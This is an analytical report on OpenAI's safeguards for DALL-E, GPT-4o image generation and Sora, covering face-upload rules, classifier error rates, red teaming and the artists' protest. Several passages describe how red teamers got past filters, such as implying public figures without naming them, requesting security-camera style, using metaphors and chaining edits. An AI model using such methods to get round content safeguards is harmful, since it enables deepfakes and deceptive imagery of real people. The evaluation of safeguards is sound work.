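The missing figures matter because DALL-E 2 had so many users, about 1.5 million by the end of September. If one in a thousand of them tried once to make a sexual picture from a photo of somebody they knew, there would be 1,500 attempts. Filters with 99% recall would let 15 through, and those with 90% recall would let through 150.

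OpenAI also had little relevant experience to go on. It had rejected face uploads since June and began inviting a million people only in July. Previous photo edits of faces had come from early testers, so the new filters had never dealt with face uploads from the general public. OpenAI could have started with a small share of its users, as it had with DALL-E 2 itself, but it gave the feature to customers with access to DALL-E 2 generally, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*. Nine days later it opened sign-up to everyone. The best argument for trying the feature without better evidence is that OpenAI could have turned uploads off again, as it had in June.

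A year later, OpenAI wrote in the DALL-E 3 system card that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation over the past year, which was roughly the first year of the new rule. This offers some reassurance, but an altered photo sent to a few colleagues is neither large-scale nor, in the usual sense, misinformation, and OpenAI might never hear of it.

### Why a photo can't show consent

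Users could upload a photo of someone only if they had that person's consent and the rights to the image. PetaPixel wrote at the time that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce this. ETCentric's *OpenAI Expands DALL-E 2 Functionality with Facial Uploads* (2022) also questioned how effective the protection would be, and added that customers had previously complained of overzealous policing. OpenAI was therefore under pressure to be both stricter and more lenient.

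A classifier can detect a face or a naked body in a picture, but it cannot determine whether the person shown agreed to the upload. In one of the first examples that users posted, Allan Harding uploaded his own Twitter photo and got back several variations on it, which the rules allowed. But anyone else could have downloaded the same photo from Twitter and uploaded it, and OpenAI would have received an identical file.

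OpenAI could have asked each user for a live selfie and compared it with the uploaded photo. This would have worked for people trying on hairstyles, but it would have excluded most family photos, the surgeon's patients and the filmmakers' actors, which are most of the uses OpenAI gave as reasons for the change. Asking everyone in a photo to confirm separately would have been safer, but few people would do that to change the background of a holiday picture.

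That left OpenAI to punish people after they broke the rule. It could close their accounts, but it first had to find out, and often only the person in the photo had a reason to complain. That person had to see the altered picture and work out that it came from DALL-E 2. Private people therefore depended mostly on the content filters. These might stop a sexual edit, but they targeted sexual, violent and political content, so they might miss a picture that made a colleague look drunk at work.

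### DALL-E 3 and the first published error rates

With DALL-E 3 in October 2023, OpenAI kept the ban on public figures and published tests of it. An early version could reliably depict public figures, sometimes even when the request didn't name them, so "a famous pop-star" might produce a recognisable one. When OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from a trial, it found about 3,500 images of public figures, or less than 2.6%.

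OpenAI then added several safeguards. ChatGPT, through which people used DALL-E 3, refused some requests and removed famous names from others. For example, it turned a prompt for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii into one for "a political leader" doing the same. OpenAI also extended its list of blocked names and added a classifier that checked the finished picture for public figures.

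To test the result, OpenAI had GPT-4, its language model, write 500 prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier found the pictures with faces, GPT-4 identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. The early version, which already had some safeguards, had produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, while the release version produced none. Zero failures in 500 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which is a strong result for direct requests.

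Direct requests are also the easiest to block, because they usually contain a name. Red teamers had found that they could get pictures of a public figure by using words that suggested the person. OpenAI's other test used 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures, most of them less explicit than the synthetic ones. About 0.7% produced a picture of one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without public figures.

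These figures supported a rule much better than anything in the 2022 emails did. They also show the protection's downside, since OpenAI refused nearly two thirds of the prompts in the second set. However, OpenAI had chosen those prompts because they were risky, and they don't represent ordinary use.

The problem of invented people in believable scenes remained with DALL-E 3. Red teamers found that asking for the style of a security camera could get around refusals or make an unconvincing picture convincing. One of their examples, a grainy picture of a handcuffed man leaving a burning building, looks like evidence of a crime even without a public figure in it.

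### March 2025: public figures become allowed

OpenAI lifted its ban on depicting adult public figures when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and gave those figures a way to opt out. The new system could make photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, along with erotic, hateful and certain violent images. The programmer Simon Willison called the policy much more permissive than the one for DALL-E.

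OpenAI reasoned that a complete ban had also prevented legitimate uses in education, history, satire and political speech. The Decoder reported that Jang, by then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create.

Both arguments are about values, and no test could have settled them. Tests could have shown how well OpenAI separated satire from deception, but its section on public figures has no such results. Overall, in tests based on the work of outside red teamers, the full system avoided producing a prohibited image 97.1% of the time and wrongly refused about 14% of acceptable requests. OpenAI did not say how pictures of public figures contributed to either number.

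The opt-out also made the person depicted responsible for sending a request. A candidate for a local council is much less likely to know about the policy than a film star, whose agents can learn about it and make the request.

OpenAI was stricter about children, and at launch users could not edit uploaded photos of realistic children. To enforce this, OpenAI adapted a classifier it had built for Sora and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children in the test and missed about 33. Its precision for children was 80%, so one in five images it labelled as a child showed something else. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, and acknowledged that it might reject photos of young-looking adults.

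OpenAI had published nothing comparable for face uploads in September 2022. One reason for the difference is that a classifier can enforce a rule about children, because age is at least partly visible in a photo, but cannot enforce a rule about consent in the same way.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2's shutdown for 12 May 2026, but by then the rules for newer models had long since replaced its rules on faces. OpenAI released the current model, Images 2.6, on 4 November. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026). That is nearly 300 times the rate at which people made images with DALL-E 2 in September 2022.

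Editing photos of people is now an ordinary feature. When OpenAI launched the previous version, Images 2.5, in September, it advertised that people in uploaded photos would be more recognisable in the results. In PetaPixel's *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model* (2026), a journalist tested this with a free account and photos of a colleague. The first picture looked little like the colleague, but the second was an unnervingly good likeness.

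OpenAI's rules for Images 2.5 mostly concerned what a picture showed the person doing. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warned that greater realism could allow more convincing political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes, and stated that such images broke OpenAI's rules. The software checked the prompt, the uploaded photo and the finished picture. It also checked the photo and the prompt together, which helps when each is harmless alone but the combination may not be, as with a portrait of a neighbour and a request to put someone in a prison cell.

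OpenAI tested the main version of Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce prohibited images, and 1.09% of the prompts produced one that passed all the checks. The rate for political prompts was 0.35%. OpenAI grouped fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire, attempts to trick the software and several other types in a category called "Other", which had an overall failure rate of 1.64%. OpenAI had published a separate number for public figures in 2023, but it no longer gave one for its rule on real people.

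An outside test produced a far worse result. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Images 2.5 for compromising fake pictures of 20 candidates in the US midterm elections, ten from each party. The model produced 16, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence the two ever met. Twenty requests is a small sample, but the true failure rate for requests like these is very likely above 50%.

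Both results could be accurate. If such requests made up 2% of the prompts in the "Other" category, and 80% of them succeeded, they would add just 1.6 percentage points to the category's failure rate. OpenAI's automated grader may also have accepted pictures that NewsGuard considered violations. A separate figure for compromising pictures of real people would show which explanation is right. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it prohibits election interference and acts against users who attempt it. This policy may deter some people, but it does not explain why the software made the pictures.

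OpenAI had more success with a narrower rule. When someone asks for a picture of election interference, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon, even if the user wants a photograph. Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* reports that Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, said the problem with deepfakes was deception, not social commentary. The rule addresses a concern The Decoder raised in June 2022, that the scene in a picture can mislead people even when nobody recognises the faces.

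Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) describes a journalist who asked twice for a realistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and got an illustration both times. The rule worked less consistently in French tests reported by Clubic. A drawing of riot police blocking a polling station stayed a drawing however much the testers insisted, but a drawing of an official stuffing a ballot box in a French town hall became photorealistic as soon as the user asked.

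## Who could use Sora between February and December 2024, and why did release take ten months?

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December. Between those dates, the only people outside the company who could use it were red teamers and a few hundred artists. DALL-E 2 had taken less than six months to reach open sign-up.

### The first users

OpenAI announced in *Sora* on 15 February that it was giving access to red teamers and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers. Some news reports left out the artists; Android Authority's *OpenAI's Sora will be ready to churn out AI-generated videos*, for example, stated that only red teamers had access. OpenAI wanted the red teamers to look for harms and the artists to explain how Sora could be more useful to professionals, so the preview was partly product development from the start.

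OpenAI said it was showing its research early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what AI would soon be able to do. Before any release, it promised to build a classifier that recognises Sora's videos and to consult policymakers, educators and artists.

At first, very few people had access to Sora. When Bloomberg's journalists gave OpenAI four prompts, its staff ran only two, saying the researchers were short of time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*. In one of the resulting videos, a parrot turned into a monkey. The demonstrations had consequences despite the restricted access. The filmmaker Tyler Perry said that seeing them had led to the cancellation of an $800 million studio expansion.

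On 25 March, OpenAI publicised the artists' work in *Sora: first impressions* (2024), which included some of their videos and their praise. The Decoder reported that Tim Brooks, a leader of the Sora team, described the same period as a stage for gathering feedback and said users wanted more control than a text prompt gave them.

### Two rounds of red teaming

Red teamers first tested Sora in early 2024, in a version without the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the product. Such tests reveal what a model can make, which helps a developer decide what safeguards it needs, but they can't show whether those safeguards work. So from September into December, red teamers tested the product itself while OpenAI was still building its protections, according to OpenAI's system card. These testers, working in nine countries, tried more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI thanked 20 red teamers by name,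 as well as the company Scale AI.

Sora gave the testers more to attack than an image generator would have. Users could upload pictures and videos, arrange scenes on a storyboard, and cut, alter or blend clips. The testers tried these tools separately and together, including with uploads of public figures.

They found gaps in the filters for uploads and finished videos. They could also turn harmless media into prohibited sexual, violent or deepfake material, and several rounds of editing sometimes produced results that no single prompt would. A filter that judges each request separately is poorly suited to catching this, because every step may look acceptable.

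OpenAI responded by strengthening its classifiers and adjusting its prompt filters and lists of blocked words. It applied stricter moderation to uploads showing people. It also added examples from the red teamers to its filter tests, so that later versions would be tested against attacks that had worked before.

This is good evidence that the testing made Sora safer, but much weaker evidence of how safe the released version was. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules, or how many of the successful attacks still worked after the changes. The safeguards also changed during the autumn, so only some of the generations tested a version similar to the final one. Testing continued into December and OpenAI released Sora on the 9th, so it had little time to fix anything the testers found at the end.

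The number is also small compared with public use. OpenAI let subscribers on its cheaper plan make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, so 300 subscribers could make 15,000 in their first month. A red teamer trying to break the rules learns more from each video than an ordinary user does, but people who wanted to misuse Sora would try just as hard and could keep going for longer.

### Half a million requests from artists

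By December, more than 300 users from over 60 countries had sent Sora more than 500,000 requests in nine months. That averages roughly 1,700 requests each, even though some joined late, such as the artist Jake Elwes, who was invited only in October.

OpenAI used the programme to decide how permissive Sora should be. In March, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, would not rule out allowing nudity and said OpenAI was working with artists to find out how much flexibility they needed, according to Gizmodo. By December, OpenAI had concluded that a tool for storytelling had to allow more on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT did. It wrote that the programme had also shown where Sora needed tighter limits, but did not identify those areas.

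After the artists' complaints, OpenAI loosened one safeguard by making the visible watermark optional for paying users. Only paying users could use Sora at launch, and the system card does not specify whether the watermark was optional on both subscription plans or only the more expensive one.

The artists' experience could not show whether giving subscribers unmarked videos was safe. According to *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, an open letter by some of the artists (Elwes, Akten and colleagues), OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. So any unmarked video that an artist properly shared had a known author and OpenAI's approval. Subscribers needed no approval, and might want to pass their videos off as real.

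OpenAI also had its own reason to value the watermark. It wrote in the system card that a video's persuasiveness may depend on whether viewers know AI made it. Viewers can see a watermark immediately, while metadata helps only those who check it. OpenAI could have met the request at much less risk by offering unmarked downloads to studios and artists it had vetted.

OpenAI described no larger trial between the artist programme and the release. Sora went straight from a few hundred artists to all eligible subscribers, whereas access to DALL-E 2 had grown gradually before July 2022. The exception was uploads of people, which stayed limited.

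### The protest of 26 November

Two weeks before the release, about 20 of the artists opened Sora to the public through a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone could type a prompt there and get a video of up to ten seconds. The page sent the prompts to OpenAI's servers using the access OpenAI had given the artists.

The model never left OpenAI's servers, although Artnet News reported that the artists had leaked Sora's code. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that a leak of the code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would have been far more serious. OpenAI could not have taken back a copied model. The company ended the protest after three hours by suspending access for all the artists, including those who had nothing to do with it. Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*,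 reported that visitors had made 217 videos by then.

In their letter, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing Sora and reporting bugs without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI planned to choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films, which the protesters considered tiny compensation for the publicity OpenAI received. They accused the company of "art washing", or using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. They said they did not object to AI as an artistic tool. More than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning, according to Quartz.

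In a separate account, Elwes recalled telling OpenAI early on that its engineers were pressing ahead without always considering the effect on artists. Elwes had thought of making a critical film with OpenAI's terms of service as prompts, but grew uncomfortable with the programme and decided to open up access instead.

OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's features and safeguards, and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. Artists only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI also promised further support through grants and events. The reply reasonably addresses any concern that the artists were working under orders, but it is weaker on the complaint about pay, because voluntary work can still deserve payment and OpenAI itself said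 the artists' work had improved the product.

The protesters were a small minority of the roughly 300 artists. André Allen Anjos, a musician in the programme, said their views did not reflect those of most participants, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. A partnership with the Strada gallery went more smoothly. The gallery proposed an exhibition of work made with OpenAI's unreleased tools, OpenAI agreed to provide access, and seven artists took part, Cultured (2024) reported.

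But Anjos had signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not speak freely, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024). It is hard for outsiders to know what the other artists thought, because dissatisfied artists risked breaking their agreement if they gave details, while OpenAI could feature satisfied ones in its publicity. The Washington Post, which Tech.co cites, called the protest unusual because companies tightly control early testers' feedback and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

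The artists may have been franker in private, and their complaint about the watermark suggests they were willing to criticise the product. But someone hoping to win a competition or get a grant has a reason to be polite. OpenAI could have reduced this problem by paying every tester the same fee and letting them publish criticism. It could also have asked an outside researcher to survey them anonymously.

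The protest does not show that Sora was dangerous. The letter was mainly about pay, publicity and control, and OpenAI's red teamers were better placed to find harmful uses. The 217 videos were potentially more relevant to safety because they came from members of the public whom OpenAI had not selected, but they were too few to establish much. Even if none broke the rules, the true rate of violations among such users could have been as high as about 1.4%. OpenAI did not discuss the protest or the videos in the system card it published 13 days after the protest.

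The protest probably did not cause the release. Red teamers had been testing the product since September, and the protesters' page seems to have used Sora Turbo, the faster version that OpenAI released in December. The developer Tibor Blaho found signs of Turbo in the page's code.

### Safety reasons and practical reasons

OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for the delay from the beginning.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Safety reasons | Practical reasons | Source |
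| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late February | OpenAI, to Bloomberg | Risks in an election year | Model not technically ready | The Decoder |
| 13 March | Mira Murati | Elections, misinformation, harmful bias | Cost, ease of use | Hetzner |
| 31 October | Kevin Weil | Impersonation and other safety work | Model quality, computing capacity | Drecksler |

Murati's comments are the most detailed. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Murati said OpenAI would not release anything it lacked confidence in when it came to global elections. Murati also said Sora was still much more expensive to run than DALL-E, because the team had focused first on making the most capable model and was only starting to make it cheaper.

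In October, a Reddit user asked whether computing power or safety was delaying Sora. Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, cited both and said the model itself also needed work, according to Drecksler's *Highlights from OpenAI's Ask Me Anything on Reddit*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also told CNBC that Sora was still in the research phase because of conversations with policymakers. OpenAI's statement does not explain what the policymakers wanted or what OpenAI had to change.

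#### Elections

Some outsiders wanted OpenAI to wait until after the American election. A February column in Gulf News noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months, and that the same schedule would put Sora's release in August, three months before the vote. The columnist imagined a fake video of long queues in bad weather, made to discourage people from voting. As with DALL-E 2, a block on celebrities would not stop such a video.

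OpenAI released Sora about five weeks after the election on 5 November, which is consistent with waiting until after the vote, though it had never promised to wait. In March, Murati said that Sora would definitely come out that year, perhaps in "a few months" (9to5Google, 2024), which could easily have been before November. Red teamers began testing the product only in September, so OpenAI would have had to hurry to release a well-tested version before the vote anyway. The election may have prevented an October release, but it does not explain why the product was not ready for testing in June.

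#### Impersonation

The gaps that red teamers found in the autumn show that OpenAI had safety work to do before release, especially on uploads of people. It had not solved the problem of impersonation by December, so it withheld uploads of people from most users and released the rest of Sora. OpenAI could have done this months earlier if impersonation had been the only obstacle, so the risk of impersonation justifies withholding that feature much better than it justifies withholding the whole system.

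#### Computing capacity

The original Sora took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). If a million people had each made one such clip a day, OpenAI would have needed about 7,000 copies of Sora running around the clock. The company was short of computing power generally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October that it faced hard decisions about how to divide what it had, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*.

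OpenAI's actions at launch support this explanation. It released a significantly faster version, set monthly limits for subscribers, and said it was still trying to make the technology affordable for everyone. Axios reported that Sora was still using a great deal of computing power when OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026.

Cost explains why OpenAI could not offer Sora to millions of people in the spring, but not why it kept the programme so small. The artists sent about 1,850 requests a day on average. Even if every request had taken ten minutes, about 13 copies of the system could have handled them, and 130 could have served ten times as many people. OpenAI could probably have admitted a few thousand users over the summer, as it had with DALL-E 2, and learned how people outside a hand-picked group behaved. Safety concerns, the model's poor quality and the wish to control publicity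 are plausible reasons for keeping the group small, but OpenAI's statements do not show how much each mattered.

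## What did the tests before Sora's release show, and what stayed restricted?

When OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, it published error rates for three safeguards: a classifier that recognised children, the checks against nudity, and a filter for deceptive election content. Each caught more than 97% of the violations in its test. OpenAI published no error rate for its filter against misuse of a person's likeness, and it kept most users from uploading media that showed people.

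### How Sora checked a request

Users could type a prompt, upload a picture or video, or do both. According to OpenAI's system card, a general moderation classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers checked the text and uploads, and Sora refused requests that seemed to break the rules. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words, based partly on its experience with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

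OpenAI ran extra child-safety checks on uploads. Software from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, compared each file with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. A second Thorn tool searched for uncatalogued abuse material, and OpenAI's own classifier estimated whether a picture showed anyone under 18.

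A language model also rewrote the prompt. It removed the names of public figures, described people by their attributes, and turned branded objects into generic ones. OpenAI did this partly to get better videos, since Sora was trained on very detailed captions. The rewriting also made Sora less likely to reproduce a public figure's likeness, because it didn't receive the person's name.

Sora took at least a few seconds to make a video, and OpenAI used that time to run slower checks. It customised a version of GPT to look for particular violations, including deceptive content. This filter checked the prompt, the upload and the finished video together, so it could catch combinations that were harmful even if each part was harmless on its own.

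More classifiers then checked the finished video for nudity, violence, minors and misuse of a likeness. At least some examined only a sample of the frames. The child-safety checks covered two frames per second and the election check covered one. If a prohibited image appeared for a quarter of a second, the child-safety checks would have about a 50% chance of sampling it and the election check about 25%. Most harmful scenes last longer, so this was probably a small gap.

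Human reviewers also guarded against child-safety violations and worked with automated tools to monitor how people used Sora. Users could report videos, and OpenAI could remove a video and penalise whoever made it. Each video carried signed C2PA metadata and, by default, a visible watermark.

OpenAI accepted that these checks would miss some misuse, because much of it depends on context. Its example was a protest scene, which may belong in a film but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. Sora's classifiers could examine the scene, but not a caption someone later added on another website.

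### Recognising children

OpenAI gave the most detail about its under-18 classifier, which it tested on 4,974 images. It wanted the classifier to flag only realistic children. OpenAI allowed cartoon children as long as the content was not sexual.

| Type of image | Images tested | Flagged as a child | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy from the counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
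| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in total, so its precision was 80.95%. Both match OpenAI's published figures, but OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracies for realistic and fictitious adults. The classifier mistook 2.6% of realistic adults for children, not 0.7%.

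The classifier flagged 31% of the images of fictitious children that OpenAI meant to allow, and these accounted for 323 of its 366 false flags. On the realistic images alone, its precision would have been 97.7%. So it was good at telling children from adults, but much worse at telling a drawn child from a real one. The second problem mainly affected animators and illustrators, because Sora rejected requests to animate a picture if the classifier found a child in it.

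The 34 missed children are a more serious problem. At that rate, the classifier would miss about one in 47 photos of children. OpenAI had separate checks for sexual content involving minors, so a missed child did not mean Sora would produce abuse material.

OpenAI acknowledged that age-prediction models can be racially biased, but it did not break down the results by race. Overall recall can be high even when recall for a small group is much lower. If a tenth of the realistic children belonged to one group and all 34 misses came from it, recall for that group would be 79%.

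The version OpenAI adapted for GPT-4o's image generator, which was set to treat doubtful cases as children, raised many more false alarms. According to OpenAI, it failed to recognise 22% of photorealistic adults as adults. It missed only 1% of photorealistic people altogether, so it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children. Such mistakes would have affected few people in Sora, because most users could not upload photos of adults either.

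### Nudity and suggestive content

OpenAI tested its safeguards against nudity and suggestive content with about 200 rule-breaking samples per category. The checks on prompts and uploads stopped 97.25% of them, and the full system stopped 97.59%, so about five in every 200 got through.

The checks on finished videos raised the result by only a third of a percentage point. The checks may have been weak, or some of the prompts that got through may have produced harmless videos that the system had no reason to block. OpenAI did not report how many of the resulting videos were explicit, so the true failure rate could be lower than 2.4%.

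The sample was also small. Five failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. Because people could try more than once, a low failure rate per prompt does not guarantee that a determined user would rarely succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI might close the account first.

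OpenAI adjusted its thresholds because of its findings, so the released version may have performed better than the tested one, but the company did not publish a second result. It had also built tests for violence and self-harm but did not publish their results.

### Election deception and the problem of rare events

The election filter had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% on about 500 synthetic prompts. Sora blocked the video whenever the filter flagged something. The filter's precision would have been lower in daily use, where violations are much rarer than in a test. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the difference.

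OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 prompts broke the rules. If half of them did, the filter would have caught about 246 of the 250 violating prompts. Because 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were violations, it would have flagged about 277 in total, including about 31 (12.4%) of the 250 harmless prompts.

Now suppose users send 100,000 prompts about elections, and one in a thousand breaks the rules. The filter catches 98 of the 100 violating prompts, but it also flags 12.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is nearly 12,400. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, even though its recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

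The result depends on the assumed share of the 500 test prompts that broke the rules. If only a fifth did, the filter wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. In the same daily use, about 3% of its flags would then be correct, so most would still be mistakes.

Sora's actual false-alarm rate was probably lower. A useful test contains harmless prompts that resemble violations, such as a satirical scene in a polling station, and these are easy to flag by mistake. Most people's prompts, such as a request for a cat drinking coffee, are unlikely to trigger an election filter. The calculation applies to harmless prompts as difficult as those in the test, so OpenAI needed to measure precision again on real requests after release.

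### What synthetic prompts leave out

OpenAI used GPT-4 to write synthetic prompts for its Sora tests, and the election filter was also a customised GPT model. The test prompts may therefore have resembled the kinds of requests the filter was likely to recognise as deceptive. A person trying to get past the filter might use wording that neither model would have produced, as the red teamers did with metaphors.

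A test of single prompts also cannot measure the gradual editing that had worked for the red teamers. OpenAI's wider set of tests included examples from red teamers and early users, but the published election result came only from synthetic prompts.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generator suggest that results can depend on where the prompts come from. OpenAI reported that, with checks on prompts and finished images switched on, the system failed to avoid a prohibited result for 3.1% of synthetic conversations and 7.1% of prompts that reflected real-world use. It wrongly refused about 10% of acceptable requests in the synthetic set, but only 0.4% in the real-world set.

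The two sets may have contained different mixtures of violations, and a video generator could behave differently. Still, the comparison suggests that synthetic tests can make a system look safer and more annoying than it is. By September 2026 OpenAI was more explicit about this limit. It warned in the Images 2.5 system card that its deliberately difficult prompts did not represent how often such requests occur in real use, and said it had examined how harms appeared in the product when it redesigned its evaluations.

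### No figures for the likeness filter

Sora's likeness filter flagged prompts to depict or alter people in harmful or misleading ways. OpenAI also had a monitor meant to ensure that videos of recognisable people received close review. OpenAI gave no recall, precision or test size for either.

The most important gap in the published tests concerns persuasion, one of four kinds of severe risk for which OpenAI assessed its most advanced models. OpenAI said it had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in the other three: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by a model. It considered persuasion a potential risk because people could use Sora for impersonation, misinformation or manipulation. It listed safeguards in response, but it did not publish a measurement of the risk or of how far the safeguards reduced it.

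The missing figures are a reason for caution about uploads of people, though they do not show that the filter worked badly. If OpenAI could not yet show that it could tell a harmless video of a friend from a damaging one, temporarily blocking both was reasonable. But outsiders could not judge how close the filter was to being good enough, or know what result would persuade OpenAI to lift the block.

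A complete block is also much easier to enforce than a rule about consent. The classifier for GPT-4o's image generator caught 99% of the 2,033 images of photorealistic people in its test, with a precision of 90.5%.

### Age limits, artists' styles and Europe

OpenAI allowed only adults to use Sora. It also rejected uploads that showed minors, even from users who could upload photos of adults. Users could request a fictional child in a text prompt, but Sora then applied stricter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm. OpenAI described these rules as a cautious starting point and planned to review its approach to minors as it learned from Sora's use.

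Sora was supposed to rewrite any prompt that asked for the style of a living artist. OpenAI said it took this conservative approach because some creators might have concerns about imitation, though it noted that artists have always built on each other's styles. The rule was mainly about fairness to artists, and OpenAI published no test of how often the rewriting worked.

Sora was also unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Euronews (2024) suggested that regulation might be the reason, and Altman had written on launch day that the delay was to "comply with regulation". Sora opened there on 28 February 2025, 81 days after its first release, according to AFP's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025). OpenAI was still restricting videos of real people at that point, so it had not waited for a solution to deepfakes.

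Altman did not identify the law in his short explanation. Data protection law is a plausible candidate, because Sora's training data included material from the public web. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the research organisation GovAI examined 375 releases of language models up to May 2026 and found 68 cases in which a company delayed or withheld a release in the EU or UK. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, and data protection seemed to be the biggest obstacle. Systems for images, audio and live video seemed to face greater barriers than those for text. The study did not cover Sora's release, but its findings fit Altman's explanation. Data protection law protects people, so the delay had some connection to safety in a broad sense, but OpenAI did not claim that Sora was more dangerous in Europe.

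Some other limits came from a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI paused new accounts on launch day because of heavy traffic, the Associated Press reported. Later that month, it gave subscribers on the $20 Plus plan unlimited videos over the holidays, through a slower queue, because its processors were less busy. Their monthly limit had therefore mainly rationed computing power. OpenAI still blocked uploads showing people during the offer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave Chat GPT Plus users unlimited access to Sora*. In April 2025, OpenAI again made new Plus users wait for video, citing high demand in *New users may experience temporary delays in video generation capabilities* (2025).

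### Who could upload a person?

Only invited testers could upload a photo or video of a person as the starting point for a video. Other users could still describe an invented person in a text prompt and sometimes get a video of one. The Associated Press described the restriction too broadly when it wrote that only invited testers could make videos of humans.

OpenAI called the exception a pilot for "a small group of early testers". Artists had told the company that animating a picture of a person was a powerful creative tool. OpenAI wanted to learn how much users valued the feature and how they misused it, so that the company could adjust its safeguards before admitting more people. Testers saw reminders of the rules inside the product, and OpenAI applied especially strict moderation to their uploads and monitored them closely.

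It is not clear who belonged to the group. In *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer on the Team plan quoted a message that their account did not support uploads containing people. Another user remembered a notice reserving the feature for the $200 Pro plan, while a third had read that Pro accounts had the same problem. A Pro subscriber described uploading pictures of people and getting poor videos, which suggests that at least some Pro users had access. These are anecdotes from frustrated customers, but OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by publishing how it chose the testers.

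Tom's Guide reported that the block, which stopped Plus subscribers from animating images of people, also applied to AI-generated people. A forum user complained that Sora rejected a picture made by DALL-E 3. This frustrated anyone who wanted to animate an invented character, but a generated face can look exactly like a photograph, and the block would have been easy to evade if OpenAI had accepted every picture that a user described as artificial. OpenAI might have made an exception for pictures with signed metadata from its own image generator, which already blocked public figures.

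### When did uploads of people open to more users?

In December 2024 OpenAI said it intended to let more users upload media showing people as it improved its protections against deepfakes. It does not seem to have announced a general expansion of that access for Sora's videos in 2025. In March of that year it let people edit photos of adults with GPT-4o's image generator, but this applied only to still images.

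OpenAI's rules on video that summer are also unclear. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, updated on 22 July 2025, prohibited ChatGPT and Sora users from editing images or videos of real people without their explicit consent, but did not specify which users could upload a person's image to make a video.

In September 2025, OpenAI was still restricting uploads to Sora's successor. It limited images of photorealistic people and all video uploads, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*. The video limit was stricter than at the first Sora's launch, when users could upload videos as long as nobody appeared in them.

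OpenAI widened access most clearly in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026). Users could now make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that they had the rights to the photo and that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI had planned to reject all uploads of minors during the pilot, but it now accepted pictures that included children and moderated them more strictly.

OpenAI said it made the change because it was continuing to strengthen Sora's safeguards and wanted to allow more creative expression and connection. Videos made from photos of people faced stricter rules than other videos of real people, and they always carried a watermark when users shared them. This was a sensible precaution, since the watermark had been optional for paying users in December 2024. The declaration of consent had the same weakness as DALL-E 2's September 2022 rule, because users could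 lie.

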